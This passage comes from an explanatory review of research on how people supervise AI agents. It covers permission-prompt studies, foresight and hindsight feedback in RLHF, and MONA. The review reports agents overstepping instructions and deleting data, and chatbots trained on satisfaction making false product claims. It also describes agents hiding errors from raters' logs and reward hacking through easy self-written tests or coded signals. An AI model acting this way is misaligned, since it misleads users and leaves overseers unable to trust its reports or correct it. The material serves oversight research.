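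Blaming the wrong cause makes the hot-stove effect worse. If a settings change causes harm but the overseer blames a deletion and bans deletions, the overseer may never lift the ban and will go on approving settings changes.

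## What has been measured when people supervise AI agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from people playing for small sums of money. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams and one large AI company studied how people supervise AI agents. None tested the description-experience gap directly, but the studies measured how often overseers miss harmful actions and faulty work. One also measured whether overseers miss more as they approve more harmless actions.

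### One dangerous command per session

In the largest of these studies, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for coding sessions. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked it. An automated check, in which a second AI model reviewed the same commands, blocked 937, or 89 percent. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check had allowed. Neither the testers nor the check blocked 110 of the commands.

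Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The description-experience account predicts this fall, because a tester who has approved 50 harmless commands has more reason to feel safe. But the fall explains only a small part of the failure, since about 83 testers in 100 approved the dangerous command even early in a session, and a long run of prompts added only another 12. Some testers may have already felt safe because their earlier work with agents had caused no harm. Anthropic also doesn't report how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command. If it did so after a fixed time, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts would include more of those who click fast and read little, which could explain part of the fall.

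The testers had little to lose because they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and the dangerous command never ran. They might have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk, although people often take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to make the automated check the default. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it reported that the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

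In data from real use, the consequences are real, but nobody knows which prompts were dangerous. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from 93 percent in the earlier post. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9 percent, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. It does suggest that few rejections have much to do with danger. Users reject 30 prompts in every 1,000. Under the same assumption, if they catch dangerous commands as rarely as the testers did, only about one rejection in 220 stops a dangerous command. Users presumably reject the other prompts for more ordinary reasons, such as a change of mind.

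The approval rate also leaves out people who no longer see prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, the users in the first group did not stop the harm, even though their own systems were at stake.

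### Why plans meet more resistance

Users reject 39 percent of plans, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. They may read plans more carefully, since plans come up less often and changing course is still easy. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a different one, so a user may reject a safe plan because it puts a button in the wrong place. Anthropic does not break down the reasons for rejection and did not plant any dangerous plans, so the 39 percent does not measure how many harmful plans users would catch.

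Engineers at the software company Atlassian rejected far fewer plans. Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024) describe HULA, a coding agent that Atlassian built into its own task tracker, in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*. HULA produced plans for 527 real tasks, and engineers approved 433 (82 percent). They could edit a plan before approving it, so a plan that a Claude Code user would have rejected and sent back could count as approved at Atlassian.

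Engineers' approval of HULA's plans was a poor predictor of whether they would merge its code. They eventually merged code for only 56 tasks, about 13 percent of the number of plans they had approved. In a survey, 41 percent agreed that the plans accurately matched the task descriptions. Felder and colleagues point out that approving a plan does not show how carefully someone read it. One practitioner they interviewed had confirmed so many requests that replying "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" became automatic.

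### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work so that they could measure which ones overseers missed. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each supervised the agent on six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task and visibly failed the automatic tests on another. Its first attempt on the remaining task passed the tests but contained a silent defect. The researchers warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

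In the first round, participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks. They then saw how their three solutions had turned out, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35. Seeing the outcomes may have caused the improvement, but so may practice, because there was no comparison group that didn't see them. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect "a trap in the questions".

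In the second round, their checks were better chosen but no more frequent. In both rounds, they did some checking of their own on about 91 percent of the tasks with silent defects. In one task, the agent wrote a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

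Participants had little sense of when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 misses with a confidence rating (79 percent), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their checking improved after they saw their results, but their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second. What people reported was a poor guide to what they did, as with Barron and Yechiam's students, who overestimated the chance of a loss and gambled anyway.

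A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. This looks like recency, in which the latest outcomes influence people most. However, those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across the study, participants fixed silent defects about as often before a visible failure as after one.

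Four of every six tasks contained a defect, so rarity can't explain these misses. Most failures happened because participants didn't know what to test. Their tests produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 of the 71 tasks, and in 5 of those they didn't recognise what it meant. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. If a harmless track record were the main cause of these misses, people who often delegate work to agents might have done worse.

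### When problems are common

Overseers also miss problems in other studies where problems are frequent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked about 60 percent of the overreaching actions.

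That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's trial, but the two studies differ in almost every way. Yan's study used only 18 prompts, each of which described an action in plain words and named the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants may also have welcomed some of the overreach, since 88 percent let the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight. The most interesting difference is that 7 of the 18 prompts contained a problem, compared with one in a whole session of Anthropic's trial.

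Another group in Yan's study allows a rough check on whether the frequency of problems mattered. For these 44 people, an AI model approved the safest-looking actions and left 10 for them to review, including all 7 cases of overreach. Problems made up 70 percent of their prompts instead of 39 percent, yet they blocked a slightly smaller share of the problems, about 54 percent. Perhaps they relied on the model to have caught the worst ones. Problems were also far more common in both groups than they are likely to be in real oversight, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens when problems are very rare.

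The remaining 35 participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about. People who decided on every action approved 40 percent. Selection may explain part of the difference, because anyone strict enough to choose "never" for a kind of action got no prompts about it to refuse.

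*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people judge the finished answers of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web. In one experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company each reviewed eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the agent's ordinary record of its steps for four answers and a redesigned display for the other four. The published figures imply that the participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They took about 230 seconds to catch an error with the redesigned display, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the redesigned display and 3.6 with the ordinary record.

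An earlier experiment by the same team, also with 12 people, compared different summaries of the agent's work. People recognised 39 percent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. Like the developers who treated a plan as a record of the work, they took a sensible method as evidence that the agent had carried it out correctly.

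*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has more favourable results for supervision. Dark patterns are designs that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. The study used 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did half of the tasks themselves and, for the other half, supervised recordings of Operator, a web-browsing agent from OpenAI. When working alone, 33 percent avoided the pre-ticked box, compared with 80 percent when supervising. People avoided 10 of the patterns more often when supervising than when working alone, 4 equally often and 2 less often.

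Much of the avoidance may be due to Operator itself. When tested without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other 5. With a person supervising, avoidance was above 90 percent for each of those 11 patterns but ranged from 25 to 82 percent for the other 5. Most failures therefore came on the patterns where Operator tended to ask the user. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so the exact values are unreliable.

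People were also slightly less likely to notice that a page was manipulative when they supervised an agent. They reported noticing nothing in 66 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the item the agent chose, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Someone watching an agent's screen can therefore miss the parts of a page the agent doesn't act on, much as someone reading the agent's text can miss a harm the text leaves out.

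These results show that people miss many problems even when problems are common, so theories about rare events cannot explain those misses.

### What practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who oversee agents in their daily work and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Forty-eight percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. Seventy-seven percent said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges.

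These answers are hard to reconcile with a trial in which six in seven testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The testers were different people with less at stake, but practitioners may also overestimate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third of practitioners have actually become less careful.

Two of the interviews match the description-experience account closely. One practitioner had grown more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Another had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests without experiencing harm. Two people can't establish a pattern, though, and the second may have been bored.

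### Six other explanations

Boredom is only one alternative. The table lists six explanations for missed problems that do not require people to underweight a rare harm.

| Explanation | Result it fits | How to separate it from the description-experience account |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation: people respond less to a prompt they have seen many times | Blocking fell from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial | Change how the prompt looks. Attention should recover, though the harmless record is the same |
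| Vigilance decline: alertness fades during a long watch | The same fall | Give overseers a rest. Blocking should recover without any new outcomes |
| Low-prevalence effect: people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare | Testers blocked 14% in Anthropic's trial, while Yan's participants blocked 60% | Make dangerous commands common but actual harm rare |
| Automation complacency: people check a system less when it usually works | Participants fixed 1 of 11 silent defects after a correct task | Ask how likely harm is. Complacent overseers should think it unlikely |
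| Lack of skill: people can't recognise the problem | Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, advanced programmers 57% | Show the same item again, with no time pressure, and ask what is wrong with it |
| Absent stakes: people don't bother in a simulation | A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks felt low-stakes | Make overseers pay for the harm they approve |

Skill and stakes could explain why most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They don't easily explain the later fall, because both presumably stayed much the same throughout. Habituation and vigilance decline can explain the fall, but not why people missed nearly half of the wrong answers when they had only eight to judge.

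The low-prevalence effect, which comes from research on visual search such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, is easy to confuse with the underweighting of rare events. The low-prevalence effect depends on dangerous prompts being rare, whereas underweighting from experience depends on harmful outcomes being rare. If an agent often asks to delete important folders but an automatic backup nearly always saves them, overseers would get plenty of practice at spotting dangerous requests, so the low-prevalence effect should be weak. But they would also learn that approving such requests rarely causes harm, so underweighting should be strong.

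Complacency is the hardest explanation to separate from the underweighting of rare harms, because both develop from the same harmless outcomes. A complacent overseer trusts the agent and so expects little harm, while an overseer who underweights a rare harm may estimate its probability correctly, or even too high, and still approve the action.

It would also help to know how often overseers reject harmless prompts. A fall in blocking can mean that people have stopped telling dangerous commands from safe ones, or that they still can but have become readier to approve everything. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such judgements, separates the two with the measure

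d′ = z(share of dangerous prompts blocked) − z(share of safe prompts blocked).

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of zero means someone can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

Suppose testers blocked 17 percent of dangerous prompts and 5 percent of safe ones early in a session. Their d′ was then −0.95 − (−1.64) = 0.69. If they later blocked 5 percent of dangerous prompts and 1 percent of safe ones, d′ was still −1.64 − (−2.33) = 0.69. They could tell the prompts apart as well as before, but had become more willing to approve them. If they instead blocked 5 percent of both kinds late in the session, d′ had dropped to zero and they were in effect refusing at random.

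The first pattern would be consistent with underweighting or the low-prevalence effect. The second would suggest that testers had stopped reading, as expected with habituation or vigilance decline. Anthropic did not publish how often its testers refused ordinary prompts, so we can't tell from its trial which pattern occurred.

### An experiment that would test the gap

A direct test would vary two things independently: whether overseers read about the risk, and whether they see what happens after each decision. Imagine that participants supervise an agent through 200 requests to delete files. Each approval earns 2 cents, but one request in 50 would destroy something valuable and cost $1.50. Refusing earns nothing. The expected value of approving is

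2 − 0.02 × 150 = −1 cent,

so participants who want to earn the most should refuse every request. All of them know that their pay depends on the results. Half also read the probability and size of the loss before they begin. In each half, some participants see the result of every request, whether they approved it or not, while the others see no results until the end. The laboratory findings suggest the following outcomes.

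| | Results hidden until the end | Results shown after every request |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk stated** | People refuse often, because they overweight the loss they read about | People start cautiously, then approve more as harmless results accumulate |
| **Risk not stated** | People approve often if the loss doesn't occur to them | People approve often, with some caution after a loss |

The classic gap is the difference between people who only read about the risk and people who only see results. For overseers, the comparison within the top row, between people who see results and people who don't, may matter more. Both groups know the risk, see the same number of prompts and work for about the same time, so habituation, vigilance decline and the low-prevalence effect should influence them about equally. If approvals rise only when people see results, the harmless outcomes are the likely cause.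 If approvals rise just as much when results stay hidden, repetition is enough to explain the increase.

The left-hand column instead tests whether people neglect a harm because nobody has mentioned it. If stating the risk makes a large difference there, much of what looks like carelessness may be due to the text omitting the risk.

A few precautions would make the results easier to interpret. The researchers should place exactly one harmful request in every block of 50, so that nobody underweights the loss merely because they happened to encounter fewer harmful requests. Showing the results of refused requests prevents the hot-stove effect. Since a stream of results might keep people alert, the other groups should see a neutral message after each decision. Occasionally asking participants how likely a loss is would help distinguish underweighting from complacency. Near the end, the researchers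 could insert one plainly dangerous command, as Anthropic did, and later check whether each participant recognises it as dangerous.

The experiment would need more people than most of these studies had. If 50 percent of one group and 70 percent of another would approve a given request, a standard calculation gives about 90 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, or 360 across the four groups. That difference is close to the laboratory gap for choices between a risky and a safe option. Anthropic's trial had nearly three times as many people, but all of them were in roughly the same situation, the one at the bottom right of the table. As far as Anthropic's account shows, nobody had told them the risk, and the commands they had approved earlier had presumably run without trouble.

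## Collecting feedback before or after the outcome is known

Developers ask people to rate what AI systems do, then use the ratings to train those systems. A mistake that raters make often can therefore affect how an agent behaves for everyone who uses it, whereas an overseer who approves a bad deletion may lose only one folder. Raters can judge an action from a description of it or after seeing what it led to.

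### From ratings to a trained model

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater compares two outputs, such as two records of an agent's work, and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores outputs to predict which ones raters prefer. They then train the AI system to produce high-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

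The Bradley-Terry model links the scores to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

If a share *p* of raters prefers A, the fitted scores therefore differ by ln(p / (1 − p)). When 75 percent prefer A, the difference is 1.1, and when 99 percent do, it is 4.6. The difference measures how consistently people prefer A, which may not match how much better A is. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method that skips the separate reward model, relies on the same formula.

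Training rewards whatever raters like, including things they shouldn't like. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies one result, models' tendency to endorse false beliefs that users reveal in their messages.

Foresight feedback is a rating given before the consequences of an output are known, so the rater has to predict them. Hindsight feedback is given after the rater has seen real or simulated consequences. Most RLHF uses foresight feedback, because raters judge a conversation as soon as it ends.

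### Satisfied shoppers with the wrong television

A chatbot can earn a good rating from people who don't yet know the outcome by making the future sound better than it will be. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate the chatbot would remove this incentive.

They define two values for an interaction. Both are averages of the user's expected utility, meaning how well things will turn out for that user, over the possible states of the world:

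- The foresight value averages over the states the person believes in after talking to the AI.
- The hindsight value averages over the states predicted by a world model, an AI model that simulates what happens next.

In an invented example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying one with 8K is worth 1, and buying one without it is worth −1. The chatbot says a cheap set has 8K, and the shopper is 90 percent sure it does. The foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the product data make 8K only 20 percent likely, the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The chatbot could raise the shopper's 90 percent by sounding more certain, but it could not raise the 20 percent, which is based on the product data.

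This works only if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user. A world model given the conversation might treat the false claim as true and simulate a television with 8K, so the lie would earn a good rating. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The conversation then still affects which television the shopper buys, but not which features it turns out to have. The world model may still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't get better ratings by causing them.

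The experiments covered online shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. Each task offered three options, each with a price and eight features. The user had to ask the chatbot about the features. The chatbot could see them, though some were marked as unspecified. A purchase that failed the user's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 when that option cost $1,438 scored 0.77.

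The chatbots were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the users, the outcomes and the human raters. It compared conversations from two stores and picked the more satisfactory one, producing 11,000 comparisons per task. To check its ratings, the researchers had 30 people judge each of 10 comparisons, and the majority agreed with the model every time. Ten is a small sample, though, and a model that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match it on all ten about 6 percent of the time.

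In one shopping experiment, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings reached a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its users' true utility was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. Training on hindsight ratings instead gave lower satisfaction, 0.41, but raised true utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, so the simulator did not have to be very accurate. In the restaurant and course tasks, immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight ratings raised utility.

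Two hundred people then shopped with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the item.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
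| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. These foresight ratings did not distinguish good advice from bad, even though the difference was large enough to turn a loss into a gain. However, the purchases were imaginary, and the harm was limited. Buying an unsuitable television is neither a rare harm nor a disastrous one, and no outcome could score below −1.

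The chatbot could also exploit a gap in hindsight feedback. One shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model also had them. The shopper bought the $950 model, which met the request. Raters in this version saw the outcome only for the item bought, so they could not tell that the chatbot had left out a cheaper option.

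In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what a chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction told users. When the product data didn't show whether an item had the feature a user wanted, the share of replies claiming that it did rose from 20.9 percent before training to 84.5 percent after. When the data showed that the item lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. The model's probability estimates suggested that these claims came less from confusion about the facts than from a failure to report them. If agents respond to training similarly, rating their summaries for how satisfactory they sound could teach them to report success without checking for it.

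### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater can also misjudge what has already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) mathematically analyses RLHF with raters who see only part of an agent's work, as someone reading a log or summary does.

In one example, an agent installs software and a rater reads the log. The agent can add a short instruction that stops error messages from appearing. If the log then contains nothing about a package, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error.

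Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure −6 and an untouched system 0. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure rates the log 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Hiding the error raises the agent's rating from −5 to −0.6 but lowers the true value from −5 to −6. If the rater thought a hidden failure was 90 percent likely, they would rate the empty log −5.4, so hiding the error would lower the agent's rating. A rater who has never thought of hidden errors is the easiest to fool, because they would rate the empty log 0.

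Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent earns better ratings by making people overestimate its results. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the agent spends too much effort proving that it did well. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. An agent might fill its log with detail the user doesn't want, because a suspicious rater would otherwise assume it had skipped the job.

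Lang and colleagues prove that the behaviour with the best ratings must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both whenever it differs from the truly best behaviour. They assume that the same events always produce the same log, and that raters usually choose what they believe is better.

Training could instead take the rater's limited view into account. In four small simulations, this led to the best behaviour three times, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings fitted several different accounts of what the rater wanted, so even unlimited data could not have shown which was right. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea in theory and proposes treating a rating as a judgment of what the person believed the AI had done instead of what it actually did. In an early example of ratings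 based on a limited view, people rewarded a simulated robot hand that was merely in front of a ball. In practice, it is difficult to find out what each rater believed.

Waiting for the outcome would reveal the failed installation as soon as the user tried to run the program. It would help little with a defect that nobody ever discovers, because the rater would know no more than before. The rater might also be more confident, since the work had apparently turned out well.

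### How hindsight can bring back the neglect of rare harm

The shopping experiments had no rare, severe outcomes. What follows is a derivation from the Bradley-Terry formula, not an experimental finding.

Suppose an agent can take a risky action or a safe one. The risky action is worth 2 with probability 0.99 and −500 otherwise, so its average value is

0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 500 = −3.02.

The safe action is always worth 1. Raters see one outcome of each action and prefer the better outcome. In 99 comparisons out of 100, they see 2 against 1 and choose the risky action. The reward model fits this by scoring the risky action higher by

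ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.6.

Training then teaches the agent to take an action that is worse by 4.02 on average, even though the raters noticed every harm, remembered everything accurately, and judged correctly which outcome was better. This happens because a comparison records only which outcome was better, not by how much, so a loss of 500 counts no more than a loss of 5.

Collecting more comparisons reduces sampling error but doesn't fix this problem, because the share that favours the risky action settles at 99 percent. The problem gets worse if the harm is rarer but more severe. If the harm occurred once in 1,000 times and reduced the value by 5,000, the average would still be about −3, but the risky action's lead would grow to 6.9. Even if careless raters picked 2 over 1 only 51 percent of the time, the risky action would still win about 50.5 percent of all comparisons.

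The result depends on how developers collect the ratings:

| What raters do | Result | Favoured action |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one outcome of each action | Risky action wins 99% of comparisons | Risky |
| Compare the totals of 10 outcomes of each | Risky action wins 90% | Risky |
| Compare the totals of 100 outcomes of each | Risky action wins 37% | Safe |
| Give each outcome one to five stars, then average | 4.96 stars for risky, 4 for safe | Risky |
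| Give each outcome its full value, then average | −3.02 for risky, 1 for safe | Safe |

Raters who compare totals would have to see at least 69 outcomes of each action before most of them preferred the safe one. The star ratings assume that a value of 2 earns five stars, 1 earns four and −500 earns one. Averaging them fails because the scale lets a disaster lower the risky action's rating by only four stars.

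Averaging full numerical values works if there are enough of them. In 100 outcomes of the risky action, there is a 37 percent chance that no harm appears, which makes the average exactly 2. With 1,000 outcomes, there is a more than 99.9 percent chance that the average falls below that of the safe action. A harm that occurs one time in a million would require far more outcomes.

This doesn't contradict the theory behind RLHS, because the hindsight value is an average over possible outcomes. The problem arises when raters compare single outcomes instead of averages, as the stand-in rater did in the shopping task. Liang and colleagues prove that ratings get closer to the ideal as the simulation extends further into the future, but a longer simulation still shows only one of the ways the action could have turned out.

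A rater who reads the odds in advance may do better. Under the 1992 formula, a stated 1 percent chance of a loss counts as about 4 percent, so a possible loss of 500 counts as 20, far more than the possible gain of 2, and the rater would choose the safe action. However, a rater who relies on the agent's description can be misled by anything the agent leaves out or exaggerates, while one who sees only a single outcome misses whatever didn't happen that time.

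### The case for judging actions in advance

Knowing the outcome can also make a rater unfair. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), people judged others' decisions, including medical ones. They rated a decision as better when it turned out well, even though they knew everything the decision-maker had known.

Suppose one agent confirms that a backup exists before it deletes a folder, and the backup later turns out to be damaged. Another agent deletes a folder without checking, and nobody misses it. Raters who knew the outcomes would favour the second agent, although the first behaved better. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) makes a similar argument about training agents automatically. Feedback based only on results doesn't separate what happened from what the agent could have foreseen.

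Luck evens out over many tasks if failures are common and the ratings reflect how bad they were. An agent that checks for backups will lose fewer files, so it will do better on average even if some of its ratings are unfair. Averaging works poorly for rare harms. If a harm occurs once in 1,000 tasks, most samples of 300 tasks won't include it, and the ratings will favor the agent that saves time by not checking.

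Developers could measure how much the outcome influences a rating. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model to score the same recorded action twice, once without the environment's response and once with it. In one household task, the action is taking an apple from a cabinet, and the response is that the agent picked it up. The same approach would work with human raters. A rater who scored careful actions much lower whenever the result was unlucky would be judging luck.

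Some harms are also too serious to cause for the sake of feedback. Nobody should delete a hospital's records to find out how raters feel about it afterwards. Simulation avoids the damage, and Liang and colleagues proposed it partly for this reason, but the simulator has to reproduce the harm. If it doesn't include the fact that a folder contains the only copy of a file, every simulated deletion will end well, and the rater will see only safe outcomes that don't reflect the real risk.

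### Approving the next step

Process supervision makes judging in advance part of training by having raters judge each step of a task instead of only the final result. An agent can still use an early step to make a later reward easier to earn. In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the incentive to do this.

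In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected future rewards.

Under MONA, it maximises

reward now + the overseer's approval,

where the approval is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the result, of how useful the action will be later. The agent gains nothing from a long scheme unless each step looks sensible to the overseer. The target is multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps together earn a high reward in a way the designers would not want.

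In one experiment, an agent wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. Its code earned high rewards but did badly on better tests it had not seen. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

In another experiment, an agent rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would improve the score. The agent with ordinary training never named the nationality, but conveyed it by describing the same finances more or less favourably. The MONA agent didn't do this.

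When Farquhar and colleagues let the approval depend on outcomes, the agent again learned to cheat by signaling nationality through its tone. In this test, they had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval for the rewritten application. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real-world consequences.

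Seeing outcomes improved the advice in the shopping results because the chatbot could not influence the measure of success. It had no way to change whether a television had 8K resolution, so the outcome revealed its false claims. The loan agent, however, could produce a good score in a forbidden way, so judging it by the outcome rewarded cheating. An agent that writes its own tests, or decides which errors appear in a log, is closer to the loan agent.

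Farquhar and colleagues respond directly to RLHS. They regard telling users what they want to hear as a single-step problem, and would address it with other methods, such as tools that help people evaluate an AI's work. They argue that for future systems that surpass human abilities, combining such methods with foresight feedback will be safer than using hindsight. But they acknowledge that a MONA agent still has a reason to persuade the rater that its next step will turn out well. RLHS was designed to remove this incentive, which matters because the quality of advance approval depends on the description the rater approves.

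Collecting feedback before the outcome is known can also lead overseers to reject good actions. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that experts first thought was a blunder. An overseer approving each move would probably have rejected it. Overseers who give too much weight to described dangers could similarly train an agent to avoid useful actions. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor by other means.

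*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval supplied by a trained model. The task is a simple game in which an agent should push one box into a hole, but can block a camera and score twice. In the original data, an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5 percent of the time, while a MONA agent with perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9 percent of the time. With Heath's best learned approval, the agent also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time, and an agent that does little has few chances to cheat. Heath's runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, so the agent may have had too little training.

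### Language models as raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model instead, as in the shopping experiments. Findings about people's choices may not apply to these models. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, cite earlier studies in which language models showed the same description-experience gap as people, but newer results are more mixed.

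In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people choices between gambles. They presented the gambles either with explicit odds, such as a 70 percent chance of $100, or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They call the difference between the two the description-history gap.

The leading reasoning models in the study, which were trained to work through mathematical problems, mostly chose the option with the higher expected value, and their choices changed only modestly with the form of the information. Models designed mainly for conversation changed their choices much more, as did most of the smaller, openly available reasoning models. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will judge a log and a stated risk the same way just because it is described as a reasoning model.

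Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices of people and models. People gave small probabilities less extra weight after seeing a history of outcomes than after reading the odds, but three of the four leading conversational models gave them more. The researchers warn against reading too much into these estimates. The study also used only three basic pairs of gambles, so it is a poor guide to how harms with a one in 1,000 chance would be judged.

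A model may ignore much of the record even when it receives all of it. In the repeated games that Horowitz and Plonsky studied, some models received the full list of past results in every prompt. In the game where one option usually won a point but sometimes lost 10, GPT-4o mini chose that option 90 percent of the time with the full list, compared with 82 percent in an ordinary chat. With the full list, 98 percent of its choices matched the option that had scored higher in the previous round. Newer models may do better, but a rater that worked like this would judge an agent almost entirely by its latest job.

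Past decisions can influence a model too. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models decide borderline refund, warranty and claim requests. The models saw each request with the written policy and three similar cases, including their recorded decisions. Changing those decisions from "deny" to "approve", while leaving the facts the same, raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Telling the model not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect to 29 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, but the researchers found no such tendency in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

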